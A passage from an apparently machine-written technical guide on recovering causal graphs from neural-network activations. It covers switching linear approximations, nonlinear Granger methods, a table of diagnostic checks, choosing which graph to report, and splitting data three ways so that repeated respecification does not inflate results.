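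The task is a larger version of the on/off gate. A network of 128 units received two noisy input streams, motion and colour, for 25 steps, along with a constant signal that set the context by marking one stream as relevant. It had to output the running sum of the relevant stream and ignore the other. In each context, the linear approximation had one direction that held its value indefinitely, while the others decayed quickly. The relevant stream fed strongly into this lasting direction, and the irrelevant stream hardly at all. One model fitted to data pooled from both contexts would average these two arrangements.

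Smith and colleagues measured error as the distance between the network's state and the approximated state, divided by the size of the network's state. On held-out trials, their approximation had a substantially lower error than ordinary linearisation around the nearest fixed point of a normally trained network, even though theirs ran through each whole trial by itself and the ordinary method received the true previous state at every step. The ordinary method diverged when it didn't receive the true state.

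However, this compares two differently trained networks, and the loss rewards one of them for being easy to approximate. In the context task, the loss barely changed the solution. In a memory task, it replaced the usual arrangement of fixed points with another, even when training started from the weights of an ordinary network. The method therefore suits networks that have yet to be trained, because applying it to an existing network could change the mechanism under study.

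It can also show that no switching is needed. Smith and colleagues fitted it, inside a larger model, to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The resulting system had the same linear dynamics at every step of every trial, so that model needed only one set of coefficients.

Later methods differ mainly in how they choose the regime. Hu and colleagues switch smoothly between regimes, which avoids abrupt boundaries. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) uses an almost-linear recurrent network in which the signs of $P$ units select the linear system. This allows up to $2^P$ regimes, with Jacobians in closed form. *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (2024) selects whichever linear system predicts best, so its training fit will look better than its forecasts on new text.

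### What nonlinear Granger methods gain and lose

Nonlinear Granger methods replace the linear prediction with a neural network fitted to the activation series, mainly so that they can find edges that cancel in a linear fit. Suryadi and colleagues score an edge by the mean absolute derivative of the fitted network. If the gate is recorded, a perfect fit would give the sign-flip source a score of 1 and the bystander 0. The on/off source would score 0.5, the same as a source with a constant effect of 0.5, so the score alone can't distinguish a gated effect from a constant one.

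In *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, Sultan and Ombao (2025) train a single network to predict all the series, then compare its errors with and without the past of one series. They tested this on three arrangements of three series in which each source acts through $\tanh|x|$. A linear model can easily miss this effect because the function rises on both sides of zero. In two of the arrangements, all true edges ranked above all false ones. In the third, a chain, the probability that a true edge outranked a false one averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over three data sets.

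These methods have no simple counterpart to the F test. Suryadi and colleagues train three networks per target, drop inputs that score below 1% of the highest score, and keep those that consistently rank near the top. Sultan and Ombao repeat their predictions with random parts of the network switched off and count how often removing a series raises the error. Neither procedure measures how much the result would vary with a new sample of documents.

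More flexible methods can also be less accurate. On simulated linear series, Suryadi and colleagues report that their own method achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.997, where 1 is perfect, while the LSTM-based method of Tank and colleagues achieved 0.652. On simulated brain scans with 15 series of 200 steps, the best of six methods reached only 0.438. These scores are optimistic because the researchers chose each method's settings by comparing its output with the true graph.

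Derivatives from a fitted network need to be checked separately from its predictions. If the true effect is $x$ and the fit is $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$, the prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but the derivative ranges from 0 to 2 when it should be 1. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) measures errors in the Jacobian separately from errors in the predicted motion. For a trained language model, the researcher can avoid the problem by differentiating the model itself.

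### An order for the checks

The researcher first chooses the lag length on held-out texts, allowing more lags for slow features, and then checks the residuals for remaining correlation, because missing lags can make nearly every later test reject. The next step is to test the squared residuals against squared lagged sources, which requires no candidate gate, and then to run product tests on the sources this identifies. Tests for changing coefficients and the comparison between contexts follow, since they can detect gates outside the recorded units. The Jacobian and the intervention come last because they take more computation, though a researcher with only a few units can compute the Jacobian at the start.

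| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals still autocorrelated | Too few lags, or a missing unit with a long memory | Add lags or units and start again |
| Squared residuals follow a squared source, and a product improves prediction | A gate among the recorded units, or a copy of it | Compute the Jacobian for that pair, then intervene |
| Squared residuals follow a squared source, but no product helps | An unrecorded gate, or a source that changes the noise | Compute the Jacobian and see whether it varies |
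| Coefficients change along the text | A gate that changes slowly, or an effect of position | Fit by position, or align texts at a suspected event |
| Coefficients look stable along the text, but contexts show a gap | A gate set by the kind of input, saturation, or different word patterns | Refit on a shared range of the source and compare Jacobians |
| Only tests for changing variance reject | Changing noise | Keep the coefficients and correct the standard errors |
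| Clear edge, but the derivative is always zero | A bystander, a common driver or a regularity of the text | Intervene with a large change; if nothing happens, call the edge predictive only |
| All tests pass, but the derivative varies | A gate too weak or too rare for the tests | Find the inputs where it varies and measure the error there |

These are likely causes, and two of them can occur together. For instance, a slow gate and changing noise would often occur together in text that moves from prose to code.

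### Which graph to report

A single pooled graph is justified when its error is within a preset margin of the error from a separate fit in every context that matters to the conclusions. The researcher should report the held-out error and the largest context gap beside the graph, and, if the edges could be mechanistic, the spread of the derivative for each important edge. For the on/off gate, the entry would be "slope 0.5, standard deviation of the derivative 0.5, error 25% above the best attainable", which would show readers that the edge is unreliable.

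Separate graphs are better when the contexts are known in advance and the checks pass within each one. The Pythia study by Song and colleagues seems suited to separate graphs. The link from "appeals" to "affirmed" belongs in a graph for court documents, and a reader could then check whether the graph for emails also has it. Each graph needs enough text of its own to estimate its coefficients. At 189 million coefficients per graph, that would mean using fewer features or fewer lags.

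If a product test and an intervention agree on the gate, the graph can show it as an arrow that points at another arrow. The equation behind such an edge is

$$y_t = (b_0 + b_1\, g_{t-1})\,x_{t-1} + e_t ,$$

and the label should give the strength of the edge at low and high values of the gate that occur in real texts. In the worked example, $b_0 = 0$ and $b_1 = 1$ for both gates, so only the range of $g$ tells the reader whether the influence switches off or reverses.

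A nonlinear model makes sense when many gates interact or each gate depends on many units, provided it predicts activations on new texts better than the linear model. The researcher can still draw a summary graph that labels each edge with the mean and standard deviation of its derivative.

Publishing no graph is the right choice when every repaired version still fails on new texts, when the sources vary too little to reveal their effects, or when the question concerns mechanism and all the edges lie within one transformer layer. The researcher can instead report individual interventions or describe the dynamics as a whole. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. A description of that arrangement may therefore apply to every trained copy, even if a graph of individual units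 applies to only one.

### Testing and respecifying on the same data

Changing the model after each failed check makes the final results look better than they are. Some failures will be false alarms, so a researcher who adds a lag, a product or a context after each one will sometimes change a model that had nothing wrong with it. The changed model will then tend to pass, because the researcher chose the change to remove the pattern that the test had found.

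Searching for contexts has the same effect. If twenty ways of dividing the texts make no difference, and the estimated gaps are independent with equal standard errors, the largest gap will still average about 1.9 standard errors above zero.

The remedy is to divide the documents into three sets before starting. The researcher can fit, test and respecify models on the first set as often as they like. They then test the chosen model once on the second set, with all its lags, products and contexts fixed, and compute the reported errors on the third. If the model fails on the second set, the researcher goes back to the first and needs a new second set for the next attempt.

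The same precautions apply to the Jacobian. Its value at a given step is exact, but if a researcher chooses a pair of units because their derivative varied most in one set of texts, it will usually vary less in another. The researcher should report the variation measured on texts not used to choose the pair, along with the number of pairs examined and every specification tried.
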